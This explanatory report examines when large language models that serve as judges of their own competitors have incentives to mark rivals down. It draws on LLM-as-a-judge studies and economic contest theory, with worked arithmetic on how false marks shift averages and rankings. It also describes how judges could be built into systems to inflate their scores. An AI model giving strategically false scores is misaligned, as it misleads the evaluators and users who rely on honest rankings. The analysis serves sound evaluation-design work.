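# Incentives for sabotage when AI models both compete and judge their rivals

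## When does an AI model judge the models it competes with?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce answers, essays, computer code and other text. Developers and researchers want to know which of these models is best, but many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no answer key. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly on such tasks, and human graders are slow and expensive. Evaluators have therefore handed much of the grading to language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*.

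An LLM judge is a large language model that an evaluator asks to score, compare or rank answers, usually those of other models. Grading well takes a capable general model, and those are also the models people most want to see ranked. So a judge is often a contestant in the ranking its scores help decide, which makes it a dual-role judge. Human contests have long had the same problem, because someone who grades a rival can rise by marking the rival down. Downgrading means giving an answer a lower score than the judge's honest assessment of it. Downgrading that improves the judge's place is a form of sabotage, which is harm to a rival's result that improves one's own standing.

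### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives a prompt containing a question, one or more answers, and usually a rubric, which is a short list of what counts as good. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidate answers and returns a result R. Three common formats are pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging.

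In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a numerical score. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) had three commercial models each score every answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and fit with the language skill under test.

In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the user asks how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life and requests three examples. One assistant repeats a phrase about the money supply three times. The other explains effects on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4, the judge, picks it and explains why in a few sentences. Judges often favour the first answer (or, less often, the second), so careful evaluators run each comparison in both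 orders. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), the judge replies with a single letter, A, B or C for "about equally good", and a model wins a match only if it wins in both orders.

In listwise judging, the judge ranks several answers together. One prompt in *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) gives the judge a query and three responses to score for relevance from 1 to 4 and then rank from best to worst.

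The choice among these formats depends partly on how many calls to the judge each one needs. Twelve models need twelve pointwise calls per question, but they form 66 pairs, which means 132 calls if every pair runs in both orders. Using a sorting method to skip some pairs is unsafe because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out. Zheng and colleagues warn, however, that pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the evaluator changes the judge.

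The judging format also determines what a hostile judge could do. With pointwise scoring, it can lower one rival's score without changing the others. In a comparison between two rivals, it can hurt one only by helping the other, and in a full ranking, moving one answer down moves at least one other up.

### Where judge and contestant coincide

The clearest case is a leaderboard on which the ranked models are also the judges. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, which were shown without names and in random order. A voting rule merged the six rankings into a single order, chosen to minimize pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) also let the ranked models write the questions.

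Developers can also use a competing model as a judge simply because it is good and already available. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps students with policy questions. Its developers compared seven models for the chatbot, and one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was also one of the judges. Only a small technical decision depended on the scores. On a public leaderboard, a high place brings reputation, and later customers, to the company that built the model. The model itself receives nothing unless someone feeds the result back into its training.

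Fortytwo is a network that pays separate operators to run models, or "nodes", on their own machines. According to the company's own account, *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025), every node answers requests and also compares other nodes' answers in pairs so that the network can return the best one. A good record gives a node more weight in later comparisons and earns its operator a larger share of the rewards. The record includes how accurately the node ranks answers, so an operator whose node marks down good answers risks losing some of that income.

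In elimination games, models vote on their rivals instead of scoring them. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes one based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymised names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, argue for staying in, and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. Only the winner gets credit, as a higher skill rating, and Murphy calls the game low-stakes. It is an unusual case because no one asks the players to assess each other honestly, so a hostile vote is ordinary play and hardly counts as downgrading. The five final voters also can no longer win, so their last vote cannot improve their own result in that game.

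The stakes are much higher in peer review, where researchers submit papers to a conference, other researchers score them, and the organisers accept the best. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, will require anyone with three or more submissions in 2027 to review at least six papers. Each submission also needs an author who has already published at a recognised venue and registers to review at least three papers. A team without such an author is exempt from reviewing, but each member may submit only one paper of that kind. Acceptance therefore brings greater access to later conferences as well as prestige. In a post explaining the policy, ICLR's organisers note that institutions use publication to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. These rewards all go to people. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and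 colleagues (2026) conclude that reviewers under such rules also compete with the authors they judge, and they simulate conferences in which every agent is both an author and a reviewer.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference organised by Stanford University and the company Together AI, required AI systems to be the main authors and also used them as reviewers. Human reviewers then assessed the top submissions, and 48 of 314 papers were accepted, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes an automated research system and its submission to the conference, lists GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models behind the AI reviewers. Models from the same families had helped to write many of the papers, but that is a looser tie than a human reviewer has to a paper of their own.

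### The judge as a part of the system it judges

In the cases so far, the judge and the contestant are clearly the same model or closely related ones. The overlap is harder to see when the judging model is one component of a larger system. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how this happens in search and in systems that look up documents before writing an answer. An evaluator uses an LLM judge to decide which documents are relevant and scores competing systems accordingly. Meanwhile, the builders of those systems find the same kind of judge useful inside the product, where it can reorder search results before the user sees them, filter training data, or label new training data.

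If a system's last step is to sort its documents by a judge's relevance scores, and the evaluator uses the same judge, the evaluator will always rate that order as the best possible, whatever a human reader would think of it. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 returned by BM25, a classic method of ranking documents by keywords. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude that it was the perfect search engine.

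Dietz calls the longer-run process a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on systems that do not yet contain such a judge, and find good agreement. System builders then adopt the judge as a component, and their scores rise, partly because the systems do improve by human standards. But the systems on the leaderboard now differ in kind from those on which researchers checked the judge, so the earlier agreement no longer shows that the new scores are reliable. A system can rise in the ranking because it has access to the judge's signal. Its developer benefits from the higher rank, while anyone who relies on that rank and adopts an inferior system is worse off.

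Dietz doubts that the usual remedies, panels of judges and varied prompts, help, because a developer can build them into the system just as an evaluator can build them into the test. Dietz argues that human judgment is different because nobody can embed it as a reusable component in the same way. That seems too strong, since developers routinely train models to predict human preferences and then optimise against the predictions. The proposal's requirement for fresh human judgments of current systems in each round of evaluation is more solid, because a developer cannot train on verdicts that people have not yet given.

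In this case, the system containing the judge gets too high a score, so the others drop in the ranking even though no one gives a rival a low mark.

### Absolute and rank-based reward

A model can benefit from giving a rival a low mark if the organisers use a rank-based reward, which depends on finishing ahead of others. The low mark doesn't help the judge under an absolute reward, because each contestant's reward then depends only on its own score.

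Suppose five models mark each other out of 10, and a model's mark for itself doesn't count, a rule known as self-exclusion. Model A receives 7, 7, 7 and 8, an average of 7.25. Model B receives 7, 7 and 8, plus an honest 8 from A, so it finishes ahead with an average of 7.5. If A gives B a 6 instead, B's average drops to 7.0 and A overtakes it. A gains from the false mark if there is a prize for finishing higher, but not if each operator is paid one dollar per point of its own model's average, because A's operator collects $7.25 either way.

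Real schemes are often less clear-cut. A conference that accepted every paper with an average score above 6 would be using an absolute rule, but the simulated conferences of Li, Li and colleagues accept the top 27% of papers in each research area, so rejecting one paper makes room for another. Agent Island is an extreme case of a rank-based scheme because it has only one winner. A leaderboard publishes scores that look absolute, but if a customer wants one model and picks the first on the list, the reward is rank-based, whether or not the organisers intended it.

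### Incentive, motive and unintended bias

A model has an incentive to downgrade its rivals when the rules reward it for doing so. Anyone can establish whether they do by reading the rules and doing the arithmetic, as with models A and B, without running a model.

In this report, a model has a motive if it scores the same answer lower when a low score would earn it a reward than when nothing depends on the score. This definition concerns only behaviour and leaves open whether the model wants anything. It also lets us define a judge's "honest assessment" as the score the model gives when it has nothing to gain.

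Unintended biases, such as favouring the answer shown first or rewarding length, skew a judge's scores without serving any goal. The most relevant here is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants, whatever the cause. Zheng and colleagues discussed it as "self-enhancement bias", and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls it "LLM narcissism", although "narcissism" suggests more of a personality than the effect requires. A model might find text in its own style easier to follow and score it higher for that reason, and it would still do so if the organisers abolished every prize.

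A model may grade honestly even when the rules reward sabotage, and a biased model may favour itself even when it has nothing to win. A suspicious-looking result does not show whether incentive or bias is at work. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 ranked itself first, but the two other judges also ranked it first.

If a judge has a motive for sabotage, the most direct source is the prompt. An ordinary judging prompt contains a question, some answers and a rubric. It does not mention a contest, and a model that has no information about the contest can hardly grade strategically in it. Li, Li and colleagues, by contrast, state the rules and the payoffs in every call to their language-model reviewers. Findings from such a setting apply to judges that are told what they stand to gain, and extending them to ordinary judging prompts requires further argument.

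Training could create a motive for sabotage without any such prompt. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some of a model's outputs and adjust the model to make similar outputs more likely. If the reward depended on the model's place in a ranking that its own marks helped decide, giving rivals low marks would earn more reward, and training would make those marks more frequent even if no one had planned it. The same method can also discourage false low marks. The survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues describes judges trained with rewards for reasoning that ends in a correct verdict, so a false low mark earns less reward wherever the right verdict is known.

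The motive may also belong to a developer that uses the model only as a tool. As the title of *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) indicates, the order of the contestants can depend on which model judges them, so a company that picks the judge has some influence over its own place. It could also tune a judge towards its own products' style, or write a rubric that suits them. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, describe a similar pressure in search, where developers have a strong incentive to build LLM-based assessment tools into their systems if those tools are the only measure of performance. A judge chosen in this way may score every answer exactly as it would with nothing at stake, so it would pass any test for downgrading even though the ranking favours the company that chose it.

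## When does a contestant gain by marking a rival down?

Economists began studying this problem in the 1980s by asking how employees behave when a firm will promote only one of them. Their theory applies to any contest in which rank decides the reward and contestants can harm one another, including contests in which AI models grade their rivals. One large difference is that sabotaging a colleague takes time and risks dismissal, whereas a model can give a low mark as easily as a high one.

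### Paying people by rank

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) offers an explanation for why firms pay by rank. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of a promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. The paper treats the president's salary as a prize that mainly affects people in junior posts, who work harder for years in the hope of winning it.

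Their model has two workers, i and j. Each chooses an amount of effort e, and output q is effort plus luck, ε, which averages zero:

qᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ

The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however narrow the margin. Effort costs C(e), and each further unit of it costs more than the last. If worker i wins with probability P, the expected payoff is

W₂ + P(W₁ − W₂) − C(eᵢ)

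Worker i wins when the lead in effort, eᵢ − eⱼ, is larger than the rival's advantage in luck, εⱼ − εᵢ. Write G(x) for the probability that this advantage is smaller than x, and g(x) for the rate at which that probability rises as x grows. Then P = G(eᵢ − eⱼ). Worker i does best by adding effort until one more unit would bring in only as much expected prize money as it costs:

(W₁ − W₂) g(eᵢ − eⱼ) = C′(eᵢ)

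Here C′ is the cost of one more unit of effort. Identical workers choose the same effort, so the condition becomes (W₁ − W₂) g(0) = C′(e), and luck alone decides who wins. Effort depends on the gap between the prizes, so prizes of $60,000 and $50,000 produce the same effort as prizes of $110,000 and $100,000. The higher amounts affect only whether people want to enter. In a contest that depends heavily on chance, g(0) is small because a little more effort hardly changes the odds, so the firm needs a wider gap to get the same effort.

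A firm could get the same effort without a contest, by paying a fixed sum for each unit of output or a bonus to everyone who meets a set standard. Lazear and Rosen showed that all three schemes are equally efficient when workers are indifferent to risk. A contest has the advantage when output is hard to measure, since it is often easier to see who did better than to say by how much. Firms typically pay salespeople by the sale, because sales are easy to count, and let executives compete. A language model's essay is more like an executive's work, because its quality is hard to measure.

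### A second way to win

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, added the possibility that workers harm each other. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate the idea in a compact form. Each worker now also chooses an amount of sabotage, s, which comes straight off the rival's output:

qᵢ = eᵢ − sⱼ + εᵢ

The higher output still wins, so worker i's probability of winning is now

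P = G(eᵢ + sᵢ − eⱼ − sⱼ)

Worker i's own effort and own sabotage enter this formula as a simple sum. Only the difference between the two outputs counts, so one unit of damage to the rival is worth exactly as much as one more unit of work. The worker therefore has two conditions to satisfy, and their left-hand sides are the same:

(W₁ − W₂) g = cost of one more unit of effort

(W₁ − W₂) g = cost of one more unit of sabotage

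A wider gap raises the left-hand side of both. Because each further unit of work or sabotage is more burdensome than the last, the worker does more of each.

Other assumptions can give a worse result. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes a two-stage model in which nobody sabotages a rival while the prize is small. Once the prize passes a certain size, every further increase produces more sabotage and no more useful work.

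Lazear advised narrowing the pay gap where pay depends on comparisons between workers, because a smaller gap reduces the uncooperative behaviour that damages the firm. It also reduces effort, so the firm has to weigh better cooperation against lower effort. Personnel managers had often defended equal pay as good for harmony, but Lazear did not find that obvious, since the better workers may resent it.

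In a simple case, effort e costs e²/2 and sabotage s costs as²/2, where a is the cost of sabotage relative to work. Let x be (W₁ − W₂) g(0). Both workers then choose e = x and s = x/a, and each produces x(1 − 1/a) on average. If a unit of output is worth V, the value of a worker's output minus the worker's costs is greatest at x = V(a − 1)/(a + 1), compared with x = V when sabotage is impossible. If sabotage costs three times as much as work, the best gap between W₁ and W₂ is half as wide as it would be without sabotage. If the two cost the same, the best gap is zero and the firm should not hold a contest. Drago and Turnbull drew a similar conclusion in 1991 for firms where sabotage is a serious threat, according to the survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), *Sabotage in Contests*.

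### Why the strongest rival is the usual target

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a victim. Chowdhury and Gürtler trace the basic idea to Martin Shubik's 1954 analysis of a three-person duel, in which the best shooter may not be the most likely to survive because the other two may both aim at that person first.

Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, showed why a contestant for promotion also gains more from the same amount of sabotage when it falls on a stronger rival. Suppose contestant i faces a strong rival j and a weak rival k. Setting j back helps i only if i also beats k, and setting k back helps only if i also beats j. Because i beats k more often than j, setting j back helps more often.

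Every contestant reasons in the same way, so sabotage reduces the advantage of the strong ones. Münster gives conditions under which all n contestants win with the same probability, 1/n: the damage is proportional to the sabotage, each contestant's costs depend on the total amount committed and not on how it is divided, and every contestant sabotages every other. In one example, two able contestants compete with a third whose costs are two and a half times theirs, and each of the three can still win a third of the time. If one contestant is far better than the others, they all sabotage that one and not each other, and the front-runner keeps some advantage.

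Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that abler people suffer more attacks and may not have the best chance of promotion. Chen made a different assumption about how sabotage causes damage, so the result does not depend on Münster's model. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite some exceptions: models in which contestants use the early rounds to eliminate weak rivals, and a model of team contests in which sabotage does most harm when it hits the other team's weakest member. Münster adds that people who are easy to harm, such as new employees who depend on their colleagues' help, attract more sabotage and win less often.

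Contestants can single out the strongest rival only if they know which one it is. Employees learn this by working together, while a judge learns it by reading the answers it grades, since a very good answer is recognisable even without a name on it.

Sabotage also tends to reduce useful work, though not in the two-worker model above. In that model, both workers sabotage equally, so the effects cancel and the condition for effort doesn't change. Useful work falls when a contest has several rounds and the contestants can see who is ahead. A worker who takes an early lead becomes the target in the next round, and can therefore gain by holding back at the start. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe another model in which contestants dislike being sabotaged so much that they help their rivals early on, or spoil their own early results, to avoid standing out.

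The most able contestants may even stay out of the contest. In Münster's model, they work harder than the others but win no more often, so under some cost assumptions they gain less from competing than weaker contestants do. A firm that relies on the contest to decide promotions may then be certain to promote one of its least able candidates. For the same reason, a developer might keep its strongest model off a leaderboard where competing models grade each other.

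### More contestants, less to gain from one victim

Effort improves a contestant's position against every rival, whereas sabotaging one rival helps only against that rival, and the other contestants share the benefit without doing anything. Amegashie credits this point to Kai Konrad, who called it the dispersion effect in 2000. In a large enough field, a contestant may therefore gain too little from sabotage to outweigh its drawbacks.

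In Münster's model, when n contestants have equal chances, one more unit of sabotage against a rival adds 1/(n − 1) as much to the probability of winning as one more unit of effort does. That is half as much with three contestants, a third with four and an eleventh with twelve. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, derive the relation behind this for three contestants, including unequal ones. The gain from a unit of effort equals the sum of the gains from a unit of sabotage against each of the two rivals.

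A firm can use the same logic by considering outside candidates for a promotion. Employees can outperform an outsider by working harder, but they cannot sabotage someone who works elsewhere, so effort becomes more worthwhile than sabotage.

The dispersion effect depends on a saboteur having to choose a victim. Chowdhury and Gürtler report an experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, but each act of sabotage reduced every opponent's output at once, so no bystander shared the benefit. A judge that scores every rival can do much the same by giving all of them low marks.

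### How the prizes affect who wins

When only the winner gets a prize, contestants mainly sabotage the ablest rivals. If everyone except the last contestant gets a prize, the aim is only to avoid finishing last. Contestants then prefer to sabotage the weak, according to a 2003 analysis by Yumoto that Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, because keeping a weak rival at the bottom is the surest way to avoid finishing there. Under this scheme, strong contestants have less reason to stay out of the contest, and nobody has a reason to avoid an early lead.

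Huang and colleagues examined how such rules affect the chance of picking the best of three contestants. If second and third place earn the same prize, each contestant attacks the stronger of the two rivals, and the chances of winning tend to even out. If first and second place earn the same prize, and luck follows one of a broad class of distributions, each attacks the weaker rival and the best contestant keeps an advantage. For prizes between these extremes, which rival each contestant attacks also depends on the exact distribution of luck.

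So an organiser who wants to find the best entrant may do better by making first place worth little more than second. This is hard to arrange on a public leaderboard, where customers and journalists decide what first place is worth. The remedy may also help less in grading than at work. In these contest models, sabotage takes effort, so contestants concentrate it on one rival and a change in the prizes can redirect it. A judge can lower marks without effort, and so has no need to limit the sabotage to one rival.

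### From sabotage to scores

Suppose K models grade one another from 0 to 10 under self-exclusion, so that a model's score is the average of the K − 1 marks it gets from its peers. If model A lowers its mark for model B by d points, B's average falls by

d/(K − 1)

A's own average does not move.

Take four models, with three peers grading each. A's average is 8.0 and B's is 8.3. If A cuts its mark for B by 2 points, B's average falls by two-thirds of a point to 7.63, and A is ahead of B without having graded itself. In general, A overtakes B if the cut is larger than K − 1 times B's lead. With more models, each mark counts for less:

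| Number of models | Fall in B's average after a 2-point cut | Cut A needs to overtake a 0.3-point lead | Largest lead A can cancel by giving B a 0 instead of an honest 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | more than 0.9 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 0.40 | more than 1.5 | 1.60 |
| 12 | 0.18 | more than 3.3 | 0.73 |

With twelve models, the 2-point cut lowers B's score to 8.12, which is still higher than A's. On a leaderboard that averages many questions, A would have to cut B's marks by an average of 2 points across all of them to lower B's overall score by the same amount.

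Excluding self-scores stops A from raising its own score but slightly increases its power to lower B's. Each of the four models then has three marks instead of four, so A's 2-point cut lowers B's average by 0.67 rather than 0.5.

Large fields protect B less than the table suggests, because an average of more marks also varies less by chance, so a small shift is more likely to change the ranking. Suppose A and B are equally good, and their peers' honest marks are independent and normally distributed around that quality, with a standard deviation of one point. A finishes ahead of B half the time without sabotage, but if A marks B down by 2 points, that rises to about 79% with four models and about two-thirds with twelve. B's average shifts less than a third as much with twelve models as with four, but A's gain in the chance of finishing ahead is still more than half as large.

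The greater difference from the workplace is that a false mark takes almost no effort and carries almost no risk unless someone checks it. A worker stops adding sabotage when the effort and risk of doing more outweigh the gain, but a judge whose marks go unchecked has no such reason to stop. If a lower mark for B improves A's chances at all, A does best to give B the lowest mark on the scale. Amegashie describes a similar experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, in which workers evaluated each other's output and could underreport it without effort or penalty.

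The dispersion effect is also weaker for judges, because lowering another mark takes no extra effort. Suppose a third model, C, has an average of 8.1. If A marks down only B, C takes first place and A is still second. An employee in A's position might decide that sabotage was not worth the trouble, but a judge can also lower its mark for C by more than 0.3 points and finish first. If A instead has to choose between two rivals in a direct comparison, it cannot mark both down, and a false verdict usually helps it most when it favours the weaker rival.

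If all four models take 2 points off every rival, every average falls by 2 and the order stays the same. But if B grades honestly while the other three take off 2 points, B's average falls by 2 and each of the others' falls by only 1.33, because one of their three marks comes from B. B loses two-thirds of a point against every rival, although its answers are as good as before. The incentive to mark rivals down therefore does not depend on what the others do. If every judge acts on it fully and gives every rival a 0, the ranking contains no information about the answers.

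### When the incentive disappears

An absolute reward, such as the earlier example of one dollar per point, gives A no reason to mark B down. Neither does Lazear and Rosen's bonus for passing a set standard, such as a certificate for every model that averages at least 7.5. The organiser has to fix the standard in advance, because if it certifies every model above the average of the field, a low mark for B lowers that average and brings A a little closer to a certificate. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010) reach a related result for teams in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*. If the owner commits to paying all members the same, nobody has a reason to sabotage a teammate to get a more favourable pay scheme.

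Organisers still have reason to keep relative rewards. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that when contestants' results rise and fall together, comparing them removes some of the luck they share. For example, a hard set of questions lowers every model's score and might leave none above 7.5, but their ranking could stay roughly the same.

The incentive also disappears if A's marks cannot affect A's own rank. An organiser can collect A's marks without counting them, or let A grade only models in a separate competition. The competitions must also stay separate in later rounds. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model of a contest with two semi-finals in which the ablest player may help the weaker player in the other semi-final, to get an easier opponent in the final. Two groups of models that grade each other would have the same problem if their winners then competed for one prize.

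Finally, B's lead may be too large for A to close. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that sabotage is pointless once the winner is certain, and in Lazear and Rosen's formula g is close to zero when one contestant is far ahead. With twelve models and an honest mark of 8, A alone cannot cancel a lead of more than 0.73 points, though several judges acting together could. Even then, A may gain by marking down the model just above or just below it, if second or third place is worth something. A judge also seldom knows the other judges' marks when it gives its own. Since A loses nothing by giving a false mark, even a small chance that the race is close gives it a reason to mark B down.

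## Do people sabotage rivals, and do they do it when grading them?

People who compete for a prize harm each other's results, and they do it more when winning is worth more. But they also hold back, and in experiments that let them grade each other, few gave every rival the lowest mark, even though that would have served them best.

Evidence of sabotage is scarce because saboteurs hide what they do. Firms rarely record it, and Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies of it outside sport. They repeat a story about Microsoft, where managers once ranked employees against each other and an engineer complained that colleagues openly sabotaged one another's work. The story doesn't show how common the sabotage was or whether the ranking caused it. Economists have mostly studied sabotage in the laboratory, where they can set the costs and prizes and see what each contestant does, as Chowdhury,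 Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) explain in *Experimental Research on Contests*.

### Bigger prizes, more sabotage

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of one employer and three workers. The employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's and losers' prizes, from 0 to 192 points. Each worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50. Effort raised the worker's own output, and each unit of sabotage cut each rival's output by one unit. Both cost the worker money, and sabotage cost more than effort. The computer added or subtracted a random amount of up to 60 units from each worker's output, and the worker with the highest output got the winner's prize. Each group played 30 rounds together.

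Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, but less than the theory predicts. For every extra 100 points between the prizes, self-interested workers should have added about 29 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. The students added 11 and 4. When the employer paid everyone more without changing the gap, the workers put in more effort but did not cut their sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch explain this as a limited kind of gratitude. Working harder rewards a generous employer and also helps the worker win, whereas giving up sabotage would reward the employer but make the worker less likely to win.

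Some workers sabotaged even when all three were paid the same whatever happened, so sabotage cost them money and gained them nothing. Sabotage averaged 5.7 units in this case, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize to win. Some of the sabotage without a prize may have been spite, but nobody could choose less than zero, so any mistake or idle experiment also raised the average.

In this basic version, the instructions used neutral words and asked some players to choose two numbers, A and B. In a second version, the instructions referred to employers and employees and called the harmful choice "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units. It fell most under equal pay, where sabotage was pointless, from 5.7 to 2.3. With a prize at stake, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The word "sabotage" seems to have deterred people more when they had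 nothing to gain from doing harm.

In a third version, the four players could send each other messages. Sabotage fell to 4.4 units, partly because many groups settled on high, equal pay in return for hard work. The benefit disappeared in the last round, when the players had no more rounds together ahead of them.

The employers also seem to have anticipated sabotage. They offered unequal prizes about 59% of the time in the basic version, but about 85% of the time in a version that made sabotage impossible.

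The experiment measures sabotage exactly, but it cannot show whom people sabotage, because the three workers faced identical costs and could not choose a victim. Picking a number on a screen is also very different from spoiling a colleague's work.

### What researchers can see in sport and at work

Sport offers real contests with public records, but researchers have to decide which acts count as sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a football study by Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2006) of what happened after a win became worth three points instead of two. It compared the affected matches with those the same teams played over the same period in a second competition, where the rewards had not changed. The study counted forwards and shots on goal as effort, and defenders and yellow cards as sabotage. Effort and sabotage both tended to rise with the reward for winning. Carpenter,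 Matthews and Schirm (2007) report in *Tournaments and Office Politics* that teams scored no more goals than before.

A yellow card is a reasonable sign of foul play, but defending is a legitimate part of football, so a team that fields an extra defender may only be reacting to opponents who now attack more. The study is based on what the teams did on the pitch, so why they did it and what they sacrificed by doing it had to be inferred.

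Chowdhury and Gürtler also cite a judo study by Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) as field evidence that contestants sabotage each other. It too used a natural experiment, a change in conditions that the researchers did not arrange.

The main evidence from ordinary workplaces is a survey of Australian employees that Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey published in 1998. Workers rated how willing others in their group were to help, and they reported less help where promotion incentives were strong. Refusing to help is at most a mild form of sabotage. The workers were also describing other people's behaviour, so their answers may reflect how much they liked their colleagues, as Harbring and Irlenbusch point out.

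### Counting a rival's envelopes

None of these contestants graded anyone. Carpenter and colleagues built an experiment around grading, and the *American Economic Review* published a version of it in 2010. They recruited 160 students for 20 sessions of eight. For 30 minutes, each student filled in form letters with names and addresses from a list, printed them, addressed the envelopes by hand and put the finished letters in a box. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds. The letters were real correspondence for the economics department, and neat handwriting and careful work made them better.

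Then all eight students walked round the room and graded each other. They counted the envelopes in each of the other students' boxes, opened one at random, and rated its quality from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable). An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. The students wrote only a participant number on their record sheets, so no one could trace a mark to a name. Later, the researchers paid a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count all the envelopes and judge whether the post office could deliver them.

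The researchers compared four ways of paying:

- **Piece rate:** a student earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. Only the supervisor's assessment counted.
- **Piece rate with peer marks:** the rate was the same, but pay depended on the average assessment of the supervisor and the seven other students.
- **Tournament:** the supervisor's assessment decided the piece-rate pay, and the student with the best result also won $25.
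- **Tournament with peer marks:** the average assessment of the supervisor and the seven others decided both the pay and the winner of the $25.

Under the piece rates, it made no detectable difference whether the peer marks counted, as the theory predicts for an absolute reward. Each version had only 40 students, so a small difference could have escaped notice, but Carpenter and colleagues felt safe in combining the two groups. The averages per student were:

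| Pay scheme | Envelopes made | Letter carrier's count, adjusted for quality | Peers' count, adjusted for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rates (both versions) | 13.65 | 11.12 | 11.74 |
| Tournament, peer marks not counted | 14.78 | 12.29 | 11.34 |
| Tournament, peer marks counted | 12.30 | 9.63 | 7.60 |

Under piece rates, the students were slightly more generous than the letter carrier, though the difference could be due to chance. In the tournament where their marks didn't count, they credited each other with almost one envelope fewer than the letter carrier did, even though giving a low mark could not help them, but this result is only borderline significant. When their marks helped decide the $25 prize, they credited each other with about two envelopes fewer than the letter carrier did, a reduction of a fifth.

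Carpenter and colleagues suggest that competing may make people harsher without their calculating any advantage. If that effect is the same in both tournaments, it explains 47% of the under-marking in the last row, and strategy explains the other 53%, which is the only part that counts as a motive for sabotage.

The researchers expected students to lie more readily about quality, which is partly a matter of opinion, than about the number of envelopes in a box. They did, but many also lied about the number. Almost 80% of counts were correct under piece rates, fewer than 60% in the tournament without peer marks, and fewer than half in the tournament with them. In that last group, students credited a rival with fewer than five envelopes 22 times and wrote down zero nine times. Neither happened under any other scheme. Still, 40 students each graded seven rivals, making about 280 counts, so only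 about 3% of the counts were the zero that would have helped the grader most.

Students gave false counts mainly for rivals who had done better than they had. A student who was four envelopes behind typically reported being three behind. Students were less selective when rating quality. The researchers estimated that they underrated even rivals who had made the same number of envelopes, by about 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale if the marks counted and about 0.10 if they did not.

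### Less work, as well as false marks

The $25 prize raised output by about one envelope per student when the supervisor alone decided who won it. When the other students' marks also counted, output fell below the level under piece rates, and quality fell too. By the letter carrier's assessment, students in the tournament with peer marks produced an average of 2.7 fewer good envelopes than students in the tournament without them. That loss is larger than the two envelopes lost to false marks.

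Carpenter and colleagues attribute the drop to expectations. At the end of each session, they asked students whether they had expected the others to report their output correctly. Nearly 90% of all students said yes, but only 60% of those in the tournament with peer marks did. Students who had expected honest reports produced nearly five more good envelopes than those who had not, and once the researchers accounted for these expectations, the pay scheme no longer seemed to lower output.

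However, students took the survey after the work and the grading, so one who had worked carelessly, or had just cheated seven others, might well claim to have expected the same from them. Students who said they had expected honesty also undercounted their rivals' work by about 0.9 fewer envelopes. This could mean that people are honest with those they trust, or that honest people assume others are like them.

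### Telling strategy from honest criticism

A contestant may honestly give a rival a low mark because the work is bad or because they grade everyone harshly. Having just done the same task, they may also notice faults that an outsider would miss, or sincerely prefer their own way of doing it.

The letter carrier in the envelope experiment provides an imperfect outside standard, because a deliverable envelope can still look untidy to a student who has taken more care. The comparison between pay schemes is better evidence of sabotage. If the students had simply been more demanding than the letter carrier, they would have been harsh under piece rates too.

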